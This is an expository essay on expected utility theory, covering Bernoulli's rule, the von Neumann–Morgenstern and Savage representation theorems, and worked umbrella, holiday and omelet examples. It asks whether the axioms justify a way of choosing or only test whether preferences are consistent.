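# Expected Utility Theory and Decision Theory: Whether the Axioms Justify How to Choose or Only Check Consistency

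## A rule for choosing and a test of preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a person should choose when she does not know what her choice will lead to. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use it. Its central rule is to choose the act with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

The rule began in the eighteenth century as advice to people who already knew what they valued. In the middle of the twentieth, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and then the statistician Leonard Savage, started instead from a person's preferences. They set out conditions on those preferences, called axioms, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses exactly as a follower of the rule would. Arguments for the rule now rest mostly on these axioms, and philosophers disagree about how much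 the axioms can justify.

### The rule at work

A person setting out on a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses this example with different numbers. An act is something the person can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. A state is a way the world may be that she does not control, here rain or dry weather. An outcome is what results from an act in a state. A credence measures how strongly she believes that a state will come about, from 0 to 1. A utility measures how much she values an outcome. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 7 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet.

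| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it (7) | dry, carrying it (7) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry, hands free (10) |

The forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, and she believes it. The expected utilities are then:

- leaving the umbrella: (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 2
- taking the umbrella: (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 7) = 7

So she should take the umbrella. Taking it scores 7 whatever the weather, while leaving it scores 10 × (1 − p), where p is her credence in rain. The two scores are equal at p = 0.3, so if p were lower than that, she should leave the umbrella at home.

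In general, the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(A, s), where P(s) is the agent's credence in s and u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome of A in s. This version works for the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. When acts and states are connected, theorists disagree about which probability to use.

A table with four cells leaves out most of what a real walker would care about, such as how hard it rains and whether she is on her way to a wedding. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce: the description of an outcome is too coarse if the agent would prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Nearly every possible table fails this test. Joyce answers that the agent may use a small table as long as she has good reason to think that the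 full one would lead to the same choice. The rule also doesn't require selfish values. If the walker would gladly get soaked so that a friend could have the umbrella, that outcome gets a higher number and the sum is calculated in the same way.

The rule in this form goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Earlier mathematicians had valued a gamble at the average sum of money it would pay. In a Latin paper of 1738, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), he imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. The average is 10,000, yet Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be ill-advised to refuse it at that price. So he averaged the utility of the money instead. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse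 proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. He then worked out when a merchant should pay 800 rubles to insure goods worth 10,000 rubles on a sea route where five ships in a hundred are lost. The merchant should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and otherwise take the risk. Bernoulli set no axioms for anyone's preferences, but derived utilities from a person's circumstances and based his advice on them.

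### From choices back to numbers

Now suppose an observer knows nothing about the walker's values and sees only what she does. She takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%, leaves it when the chance is below 30%, and is indifferent at exactly 30%. Which numbers would fit these choices?

The observer can put the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0, since the ends of the scale are chosen for convenience, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. The walker is indifferent between leaving it and taking it at that chance, so the dry walk with the umbrella must also be worth 7. For a second walker, who switches at 60%, the same outcome would be worth 4. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this way of measuring values in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took it up later.

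Both walkers put the three outcomes in the same order. Numbers that record only an order are ordinal utilities. They resemble the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which topaz scores 8 and talc 1 only because topaz scratches talc. The expected utility rule needs more than an order. At a 50% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 5 for both walkers. Taking it scores 7 for the first walker, who should take hers, but only 4 for the second, who should not. The rule therefore needs interval utilities, in which the sizes of the gaps also matter. For the first walker, carrying an umbrella lies seven tenths of the way up from wet to dry and hands-free, and for the second only four tenths. Doubling all the first walker's numbers and adding 5, to get 25, 19 and 5, does not change the advice, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. For the same reason, comparing the two scales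 cannot show that the first walker minds rain more than the second does.

Decision theory starts from an agent's preferences, her rankings of one option above another, but there is disagreement about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat it as a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. The difference matters for the axioms, which are conditions that preferences are required to meet. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. If preferences are dispositions to choose, she satisfies this almost automatically, because she has to do something. If they are judgements, she may well have no view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to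 read or for two more people to live to sixty. A second axiom, transitivity, requires that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A.

These two axioms are enough for a small representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described by numbers combined in a certain formula. For any finite set of options, someone can assign ordinal utilities that match the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. This is because complete and transitive preferences form a ranking without gaps or loops, and any such ranking can be numbered. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage add axioms about risky options and yield interval utilities and the expected utility formula.

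The larger theorems are needed because the observer got 7 by assuming that the walker weights utilities by their probabilities. A more anxious walker might treat a 70% chance of staying dry as if it were 49%. She could also switch at 30%, but her utility for carrying the umbrella would then be 4.9. The observer cannot distinguish the two walkers from one switching point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with axioms about preferences, and Savage also derived the agent's credences from her choices.

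### Four claims about the walker

Arguments about expected utility often slide from one claim to another that sounds much like it, and four of them need to stay apart.

The weakest claim is that the walker's preferences are consistent, meaning that they jointly satisfy the axioms. They would be inconsistent if, for example, she took the umbrella at a 40% chance of rain but left it at 60%, even though she always prefers being dry to being wet. Her first choice fits the formula only if carrying the umbrella is worth at least 6, and her second only if it is worth at most 4, so no single value fits both choices.

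The next claim is that her preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility. Given the axioms and some technical assumptions, this can be proved from the first claim. But it only describes what fits her preferences, and doesn't imply that she has ever compared two averages or that the numbers stand for anything in her head.

Whether the agent ought to choose by the rule is a separate question. Lara Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that "maximize expected utility" can mean two things. It can mean that the agent should take the utilities she has and choose the act with the highest average utility, or it can mean only that her preferences should fit some utility function. The axioms are equivalent only to the second instruction.

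The umbrella example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a walker values the outcomes at 10, 7 and 0, but out of habit takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 60%. She passes the second test, because her choices are consistent and fit utilities of 10, 4 and 0. Yet when the chance of rain is 50%, she leaves the umbrella at home. By her own values, that choice has an expected value of 5, while taking the umbrella would have given her 7.

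Whether this description of her makes sense depends on what utilities are. Realists think that credences and utilities are states of mind that exist apart from preferences, so for them the walker has made a mistake about means and ends. Constructivists think that the numbers only summarize preferences, so for them no 7 exists apart from her preferences, and she can't have acted against it. Thoma observes that a constructivist can hardly tell anyone to maximize expected utility in the first sense, because a person with consistent preferences already does so by acting on them, and a person with inconsistent ones has no utility function to maximize. The constructivist can only advise people to be consistent. The philosopher Martin Peterson objects that a theory that starts from the agent's preferences between acts can't tell her which act to prefer, because she must already have those preferences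 before the theory applies.

The last claim is that her beliefs and values are sound. Suppose a walker hears the forecast of 80%, ignores it for no reason, and puts the chance of rain at 5%. Leaving the umbrella now scores 9.5, against 7 for taking it, so she leaves it, as the rule requires, and will probably get drenched. Her credence is at fault, but it violates neither the axioms nor the rule. Buchak compares the axioms with logic, which can show that a set of beliefs is consistent without showing that there is any evidence for them. Many defenders of the theory readily accept this limit. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, presents his principles as conditions of consistency, which permit some patterns of believing, valuing and acting and rule out others, but do not dictate any particular belief, value or act.

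### Guiding, assessing and predicting

People also use the theory in different ways. A walker who works out the two averages before leaving is using it to guide her choice. A friend who asks afterwards whether she chose well, given what she believed and wanted, is using it to assess the choice. A shopkeeper who orders stock for a wet week may use it to predict what she and a few hundred others will do.

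Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky looks grey, and has never calculated an expected utility, can still pass the friend's assessment. Thoma notes that the rule might even be the right standard but a bad guide, if most people are poor at working out expected utilities and do better with rough habits. The theory's many bad predictions also do not settle how people should choose.

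José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher, has argued that no single version of the theory can do all three jobs. Buchak (2009), reviewing his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses one of his examples, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tend to choose saving 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, they tend to gamble. A theorist has to treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes to predict these answers, but has good reason to treat them as the same outcome when assessing the answers.

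Bermúdez concludes that the theory cannot do any of the jobs, because each depends on the others; in particular, a standard has force over an agent only if she can deliberate with it. Buchak doubts this because an assessor may fault the walker for things that never entered her deliberation, such as an option she overlooked. A standard for judging choices therefore need not also be a guide for making them. That reply looks right, but it leaves open that the axioms might be a good standard for finding fault with preferences and still give little help to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

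Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, described the normative side of his theory as "a set of criteria of consistency for us to apply to our own decisions". Bernoulli's merchant wanted advice on whether to insure his cargo, which the axioms may not provide. The fact that consistent preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility may give a person some reason to choose by that rule. If it doesn't, the theorems provide only a test of whether her preferences fit together, and the rule needs some other justification.

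## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: what goes in and what comes out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is simpler than Savage's because it does not model the agent's beliefs. The probabilities are given, as they are in roulette, and the theorem concerns only the utilities that represent her preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numerical utilities for a theory of games. In many games a player does best to choose his move at random, so that his opponent can't predict it, and comparing random plans means averaging the utilities of their possible outcomes. But in the 1930s and 1940s, as Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*, economists rebuilt their subject on preferences alone and seemed to have eliminated utility for good. Their indifference curves, which connect bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally, require only an order of preference, which doesn't provide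 numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that anyone who assumed enough to draw indifference curves could get numerical utility with very little more effort.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern added chance to the ranking of outcomes. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, an observer knows only the order of her preferences. Suppose the observer then offers her a choice between a cup of coffee and a coin toss that decides whether she gets tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, they thought it plausible to conclude that she prefers coffee to milk by more than she prefers tea to coffee. By varying the odds, the observer can find out how much more.

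### Four conditions on preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her options also include lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a ticket with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. A guaranteed holiday counts as a lottery with one prize, and a lottery's prize may be a ticket for another lottery.

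**Completeness** now covers lotteries as well as holidays, so the traveller must be able to compare even a 31% chance of Cardiff with a 44% chance of Bangkok, where both lotteries otherwise give Amsterdam. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that people can always do this. They kept the axiom because indifference curves also required it, so economists who used those curves could not consistently object. They thought a theory without the axiom was possible, but utility would then be a list of several numbers, and they did not develop it.

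**Transitivity** requires the traveller, given what she has said, to rank Cardiff above Amsterdam. Some philosophers doubt that preferences must always be transitive. Suppose a buyer compares three cars in pairs, and notices mainly speed in the first comparison, safety in the second and beauty in the third. She could then prefer car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described option shouldn't depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes something the buyer cares about, the description of the car should include that change.

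**Continuity** requires that, for any three options ranked by preference, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the middle option for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst. For this traveller, Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. The axiom rules out outcomes so terrible that she would not accept any chance of them, however small, for a modest gain. Many people feel this way about risking death for $10. Yet the encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed. This is a fair reply to people who have considered the danger from traffic, but someone who crosses without thinking about the risk has not really accepted it.

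**Independence** requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Suppose two tickets each give the traveller a 60% chance of going to Amsterdam. The other 40% is a chance of going to Cardiff on one ticket and to Bangkok on the other. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, so she must prefer the ticket that includes Cardiff. The same holds for any other chance of Amsterdam below 100%, provided it is the same on both tickets. If she were indifferent between Cardiff and Bangkok, she would have to be indifferent between the tickets.

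This reasoning would fail for goods that a person gets together, since a left shoe is worth much more to someone who also has the right one. But a lottery ticket never brings two prizes at once, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that its prizes therefore cannot complement each other. A person may still care about a prize she misses, though, and many people violate the axiom in a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

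Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, call independence the most important innovation among the axioms, but it is not on von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied mixing directly to utilities, each of which stands for a whole class of equally good options. This assumes that equally good options can replace each other inside a lottery. Later versions of the theorem state the assumption explicitly, which makes it much easier to dispute.

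### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem states that an agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. The expected utility of a lottery that gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

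p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The theorem also includes a uniqueness clause, by which any other function v that fits the same preferences in the same way must equal a × u + b for some positive number a and some number b. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

To follow the argument with the three holidays, we first assign the number 1 to the best outcome, Cardiff, and 0 to the worst, Amsterdam. If the traveller were indifferent among all her outcomes, they would all get the same number. Independence implies that, among tickets offering only these two prizes, she must prefer those with a higher chance of Cardiff. For example, one ticket might offer a 70% chance of Cardiff and another a 40% chance. We can arrange 100 equally likely numbers so that both tickets bring Cardiff on the same 40 and Amsterdam on the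 same 30. On the remaining 30, the first ticket brings Cardiff and the second brings Amsterdam, so her preference for Cardiff determines which ticket she prefers.

The next step uses continuity to give every other outcome a number. The traveller finds each one exactly as good as a gamble that gives some chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise. That chance becomes the outcome's utility. Only one chance can fit, since she prefers a higher chance of Cardiff to a lower one. For Bangkok it is 3/4, so u(Bangkok) = 0.75. With thirty destinations, she would have to make twenty-eight such judgements.

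Independence lets us replace the prizes in any lottery one at a time. Wherever the lottery offers Bangkok, we can substitute a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Because the agent finds this ticket exactly as good as Bangkok, she must find the new lottery exactly as good as the old one. Once we have replaced every intermediate prize, the total chance of Cardiff is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), and the only other prize is Amsterdam. The expected utility of a lottery is therefore the chance of the best prize in a simple ticket that the agent finds equally good. Of two simple tickets, she prefers the one with the higher chance of Cardiff, so by transitivity she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

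The proof in the other direction is easier. Someone who ranks lotteries by an average of this kind satisfies the axioms. Any two averages can be compared, and if one is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. As the chance of the best prize rises from 0 to 1, the average passes through every value in between, which gives continuity. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, narrows the gap between their averages but can't reverse it, which gives independence.

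The uniqueness clause follows from the judgement about Bangkok. Suppose another scale gives Amsterdam the number b and Cardiff the number a + b. Bangkok is as good as the 3/4 ticket, so its number must be 3/4 × (a + b) + 1/4 × b = 0.75a + b. With a = 4 and b = 1, Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok then has four times the utility of Amsterdam, but on the original scale Amsterdam has 0 and the ratio is undefined. It is therefore meaningless to call Bangkok four times as good as Amsterdam.

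### A preference the traveller never stated

Suppose someone now offers the traveller two tickets. One gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and the other a 50% chance of Bangkok, and both send her to Amsterdam otherwise. She has never thought about this pair. The expected utilities are:

- the Cardiff ticket: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.40
- the Bangkok ticket: (0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.375

So if she accepts the axioms, she should take the Cardiff ticket. We can reach the same conclusion without utilities, in steps that show what came from her and what came from the axioms.

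| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cardiff is better than Bangkok, and Bangkok than Amsterdam | the traveller |
| Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise | the traveller |
| A 50% chance of Bangkok is as good as a 50% chance of that 3/4 ticket | independence |
| A 50% chance of the 3/4 ticket is a 37.5% chance of Cardiff | multiplying the probabilities |
| A 40% chance of Cardiff is better than a 37.5% chance | independence |
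| The Cardiff ticket is better than the Bangkok ticket | transitivity |

The traveller has learned something from her own judgements, much as a person can learn a theorem from premises she already believed. Professional decision analysts use such derivations to work out hard choices from easier ones. But the result is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. If she had judged Bangkok equal to an 80% chance of Cardiff, the two tickets would have tied at 0.40, and at 81% the Bangkok ticket would have ranked higher. Few people can tell whether a holiday in Bangkok is as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff or an 81% chance.

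She might also look at the two tickets and find that she prefers the Bangkok one after all. Her judgements are then inconsistent with the axioms, which don't determine which judgement to give up. She could drop her preference for the Bangkok ticket, or decide that 3/4 was too low. If she is sure of both, she could reject independence.

### Outside probabilities and a preference about everything

The derivation used the figure 3/4 as a fact about the ticket. If the traveller instead suspected that the machine was rigged, and privately put the chance of Cardiff at 1/2, her indifference would give Bangkok a utility of 0.5. As with the anxious walker, an observer couldn't detect this from her indifference alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by treating probability as long-run frequency, which is the same for everyone. They added in a footnote that anyone who disliked this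 reading could set up axioms for probability and preference together, as Savage later did.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given. This works for a gambler who trusts the roulette wheel and knows that each number has a 1 in 37 chance. It works less well for a mountaineer, who may have excellent weather records for the region and still have to ask how reliable they are and whether they apply to the day of her climb. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem does not yet amount to a decision theory.

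The theorem also assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery that can be built from her outcomes. The proof needs these preferences because it proceeds by comparing one lottery with another. The chain about the two tickets included a ticket with a 37.5% chance of Cardiff. No such ticket is for sale, but if the traveller had no attitude to it, the chain would break. Another traveller's judgements would require other tickets, so for the theorem to hold for every agent who meets the axioms, the options must include all mixtures. Schmeidler and Wakker call this assumption "heroic" in some cases. They observe that it only partly fits the games for which von Neumann and Morgenstern designed the theory, because a player can roll dice to make any lottery over his own moves, but not over the consequences.

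Multiplying probabilities, as in the table, also requires the traveller to treat a ticket whose prize is another ticket as equivalent to a single ticket with the combined odds. Someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws, or can't bear it, might not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern included this condition among their axioms and admitted that it came closest to ruling out pleasure in gambling itself. They still thought it plausible, at least until economists had a much more refined psychology.

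If the demand for preferences over everything is taken literally, the theorem applies only to someone who already ranks the two tickets, which brings back Peterson's complaint. But the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker condition, which, according to the encyclopedia, most decision theorists accept. An agent's preferences may have gaps, as long as she could fill them without breaking the other axioms. The traveller can then begin with two judgements and no view about the tickets, and the axioms leave her only one way to fill that gap.

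### The dispute over what the numbers measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with heat. People once knew only that one body felt warmer than another, and they could not have guessed from this that temperature would become a number, as it did when physicists studied how gases behave. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already noted that utility would become numerical too if people could judge whether two differences in utility were equal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that repeatable observations could settle such judgements, so they relied instead on choices that an observer could record, such as one between coffee and a gamble decided by a coin toss.

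It is less clear what the recorded numbers measure, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remarks support two readings. In the coffee example, they treated a choice as evidence about the size of a preference. But a few pages later they asked whether they had begged the question, since averaging had followed so easily from the axioms, and answered that they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". On this definition, 0.75 is the number for Bangkok that makes the averages match the traveller's preferences, and it may have little to do with how much she would enjoy the place. The definition also leaves no room for a separate utility of gambling. Any taste for risk compatible with the axioms is already part of the numbers, and von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that at this level nobody could describe it separately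 without contradiction.

Economists who had only just given up numerical utility were suspicious of the theory. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, names Savage, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak as early supporters and Paul Samuelson as a severe critic. The four debated the theory by letter during 1950. By the end, Samuelson had accepted it and Savage had changed his reasons for supporting it.

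Even after the theory was accepted, it was unclear what its numbers measured. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), argued that economists were using "utility" in two senses. Nineteenth-century writers had meant an amount of satisfaction, which a person could in principle judge by introspection, without considering risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers came from choices among risks, and the two measures need not agree. Suppose the traveller expects to enjoy Bangkok exactly halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but is cautious and won't give up a certain Bangkok for less than a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is then 0.5 in the older sense and 0.75 in the newer one.

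William Baumol went further in *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958). In a sentence quoted on Econlib, he promised to show that the new index was "just an ordinal measure" in the neoclassical economist's sense. He argued that the index exists to predict how a person will rank lotteries. The sizes of the gaps matter for that calculation, but they were never meant to record how strongly she feels. Baumol's conclusion is compatible with the uniqueness clause, even though the clause makes the numbers more than an order. The clause assumes that the observer will combine the numbers by averaging, and other formulas could describe the same ranking with different numbers. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) report that, by the standards of present-day microeconomics, cardinal utility functions still cannot properly represent choices.

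Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, warned against the related mistake of using utilities to explain preferences. In their view, the preferences come first and an observer chooses the numbers to fit them, so it is wrong to say that the traveller prefers the Cardiff ticket because its utility is 0.40 and the other's is only 0.375. The warning seems right for utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. If the traveller has a reason to take the Cardiff ticket, it lies in her judgement about Bangkok and in whatever makes independence convincing to her.

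The theorem does not support averaging amounts of satisfaction, Ellsberg's older kind of utility, though a defender of the rule might want to use them because they could explain a preference. The cautious traveller satisfies all four axioms. If she maximized expected enjoyment, she would swap a certain trip to Bangkok, with an expected enjoyment of 0.5, for a 60% chance of Cardiff, with an expected enjoyment of 0.6. She doesn't want to make that swap, and the theorem gives her no reason to.

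## Savage's theorem: probabilities as well as utilities from preferences

Most uncertain decisions do not come with known probabilities. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey tried to measure both a person's beliefs and her values from her choices. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, summarize his reasoning as the idea that if credences and utilities together determine a rational person's choices, an observer should be able to work back from the choices to both. The two are hard to separate, because someone who turns down a bet on rain may doubt that it will rain or may not want the prize. Ramsey therefore looked for an event that the person does not care about for its own sake and that her bets show she considers exactly as likely as not. Her choices among gambles on this event reveal her utilities, which can then be used to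 measure her other credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey never gave a full proof. Few people knew of his essay until Savage published his own theory in 1954.

Savage worked in the opposite order, deriving the credences first and the utilities afterwards.

### Acts as rows in a table

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, introduced his framework with an example about making an omelet. A man comes home after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelet. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and he must either use it or waste it.

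| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

For Savage, an act is a row of such a table, or mathematically, a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Two ways of behaving that lead to the same outcome in every state count as one act. If the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, he needs four columns instead of two. If he might have to decide again later, he needs more rows, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong".

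Savage also needed events, which are sets of states. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 4,096 states, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event that contains twelve of them.

### Seven postulates

Savage stated seven postulates about a person's preferences between acts. Some look like demands that a reasonable person should meet, while others are needed only for the proof.

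| | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences between acts are complete and transitive. | a demand of reason |
| P2 | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome does not affect the preference between them. | a demand of reason |
| P3 | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs, leaving aside events she considers virtually impossible. | a demand of reason, if the outcomes are suitably described |
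| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | a demand of reason |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all acts. | excludes a trivial case |
| P6 | Suppose she prefers one act to another. For any outcome, however good or bad, she can divide the states into a finite number of events, each so unlikely that putting this outcome into either act in just one of them would not change her preference. | makes the proof work |
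| P7 | If she prefers an act to every outcome that another act might bring, she ranks it at least as high as the other act. The same holds in reverse. | reasonable in itself, but the proof needs it only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes |

P2 comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying some property and wonders how the next presidential election will affect its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing which. Savage could not use this reasoning directly as a postulate, because it refers to what the businessman would prefer if he knew the winner, and the theory so far contained only preferences between acts. P2 instead requires that if two investments bring the same outcome when the Democrat wins, a preference between them depends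 only on what they bring when the Republican wins. That preference can then be treated as a preference given a Republican victory. P2 plays the same role as independence in the earlier theorem, and it is plausible only when the acts don't affect how likely the states are.

P3 seems to have obvious counterexamples. Someone buying something for a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but reverse her preference if she learns there will be no water nearby. Savage answered that outcomes in his sense are experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the others swim, rather than things like owning a bathing suit. She would rank those experiences in the same order wherever the picnic took place.

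Schmeidler and Wakker note that anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies P1 to P4 and P7, but may violate P5 and P6. The walker with the umbrella violates P6 because her table has only two states, so she can't divide rain into less likely events. Yet she follows the rule perfectly, so violating P6 is not a sign of bad reasoning. Savage thought P6 was easy to satisfy by adding coin tosses to the description of the world, since any particular sequence of heads and tails has a negligible probability if it is long enough. But P6 also excludes some people who have definite views about what they value. In *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, Molnar (2017) imagines an economist who accepts the other six postulates and would not bet her life against a penny at any odds. Her refusal raises the same doubt about P6 as about continuity.

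### From bets to probabilities, and then to utilities

Suppose a person has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. Someone offers her a dollar if the egg she picks turns out to be good. He will replace both eggs with good ones either way, so her breakfast doesn't depend on the result. If she picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that she thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. In his theory, this is what "more likely" means. P4 ensures that she would make the same choice for a penny. Savage admitted that someone might change her mind as the prize rose, because a penny had not been worth much thought, and he set this problem aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

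Her preferences among bets of this kind rank all events. The first five postulates give the ranking the properties that a ranking by likelihood should have. For example, if she would rather bet on horse A than on horse B, she would also rather bet on "A or C" than on "B or C". This follows from P2, because the two wider bets pay the same if C wins.

P6 makes it possible to derive numerical probabilities from the ranking. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all the postulates can divide the states into as many equally likely events as she wants. If she divides them into 1,000, each must have a probability of 1/1,000. If she thinks rain is at least as likely as 300 of these events together, but less likely than 301, her credence in rain lies between 0.300 and 0.301. As the division gets finer, this interval narrows to a single number. No other probability function can fit the same ranking,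 since any function that fits it must also give each of the 1,000 events a probability of 1/1,000, and likewise for every finer division.

Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many outcomes is a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. So if a person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

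### What Savage wanted the postulates for

Savage accepted that his postulates could predict behaviour, but only crudely. He was more interested in applying them to his own choices, and compared them with logic. We can use logic to predict that other people will believe what obviously follows from their beliefs, though they often don't. But we use it mainly to find contradictions among our own beliefs and to derive new beliefs from old ones. Savage likewise wanted his postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency" and, where possible, "to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones".

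The man with the omelet may not know whether to bother with the saucer. Suppose his easier preferences give a six-egg omelet a utility of 10, a five-egg omelet 7 and no omelet 0, and that washing a saucer or wasting one good egg costs him 1. If p is his credence that the egg is rotten, the expected utilities are:

- bowl: 10 − 10p
- saucer: 9 − 3p
- throwing it away: 6 + p

The bowl is best if p is below 1/7, throwing the egg away is best if p is above 3/4, and the saucer is best in between. He may have no idea what p is, but if he would rather bet on drawing an ace from a pack of cards than on the egg being rotten, p must be below 1/13, and he should use the bowl. As with the traveller's two tickets, the answer is only as reliable as the easier judgements behind it. Savage thought that people do use the opinions they feel sure of to correct those they feel unsure of, but complained that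 neither his theory nor any other he knew could make this distinction precise.

Savage imagined a person who rarely makes mistakes in logic but rejects the postulates, because he would rather follow his own taste than a theory Savage had concocted. "I don't see how I could really controvert him", Savage wrote. He could only describe his own experience. When he noticed that he preferred one act to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to reverse one of the preferences.

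This supports the postulates only for people who feel the same discomfort. It also concerns transitivity, while most of the later dispute has been about P2, which Savage himself violated when Allais first tested him.

### Acts that nobody could perform

The omelet table has two states and six outcomes, so there are 36 possible acts, each a possible row of the table. Savage's theory requires the man to have preferences among all of them, though he can perform only three. One of the other 33 produces a five-egg omelet and a wasted good egg if the sixth egg is rotten, which is impossible because there would then be no good egg to waste. In a larger example from Schmeidler and Wakker, with eight states, four outcomes and three feasible acts, the agent can only imagine the other 65,533 acts.

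Savage needed such acts because he compared outcomes by comparing constant acts, which bring the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu illustrate the problem with a traveller who decides to fly to a nearby city. One possible outcome is arriving by plane at a certain time. The proof requires an act that brings this outcome, or something exactly as good, even in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight.

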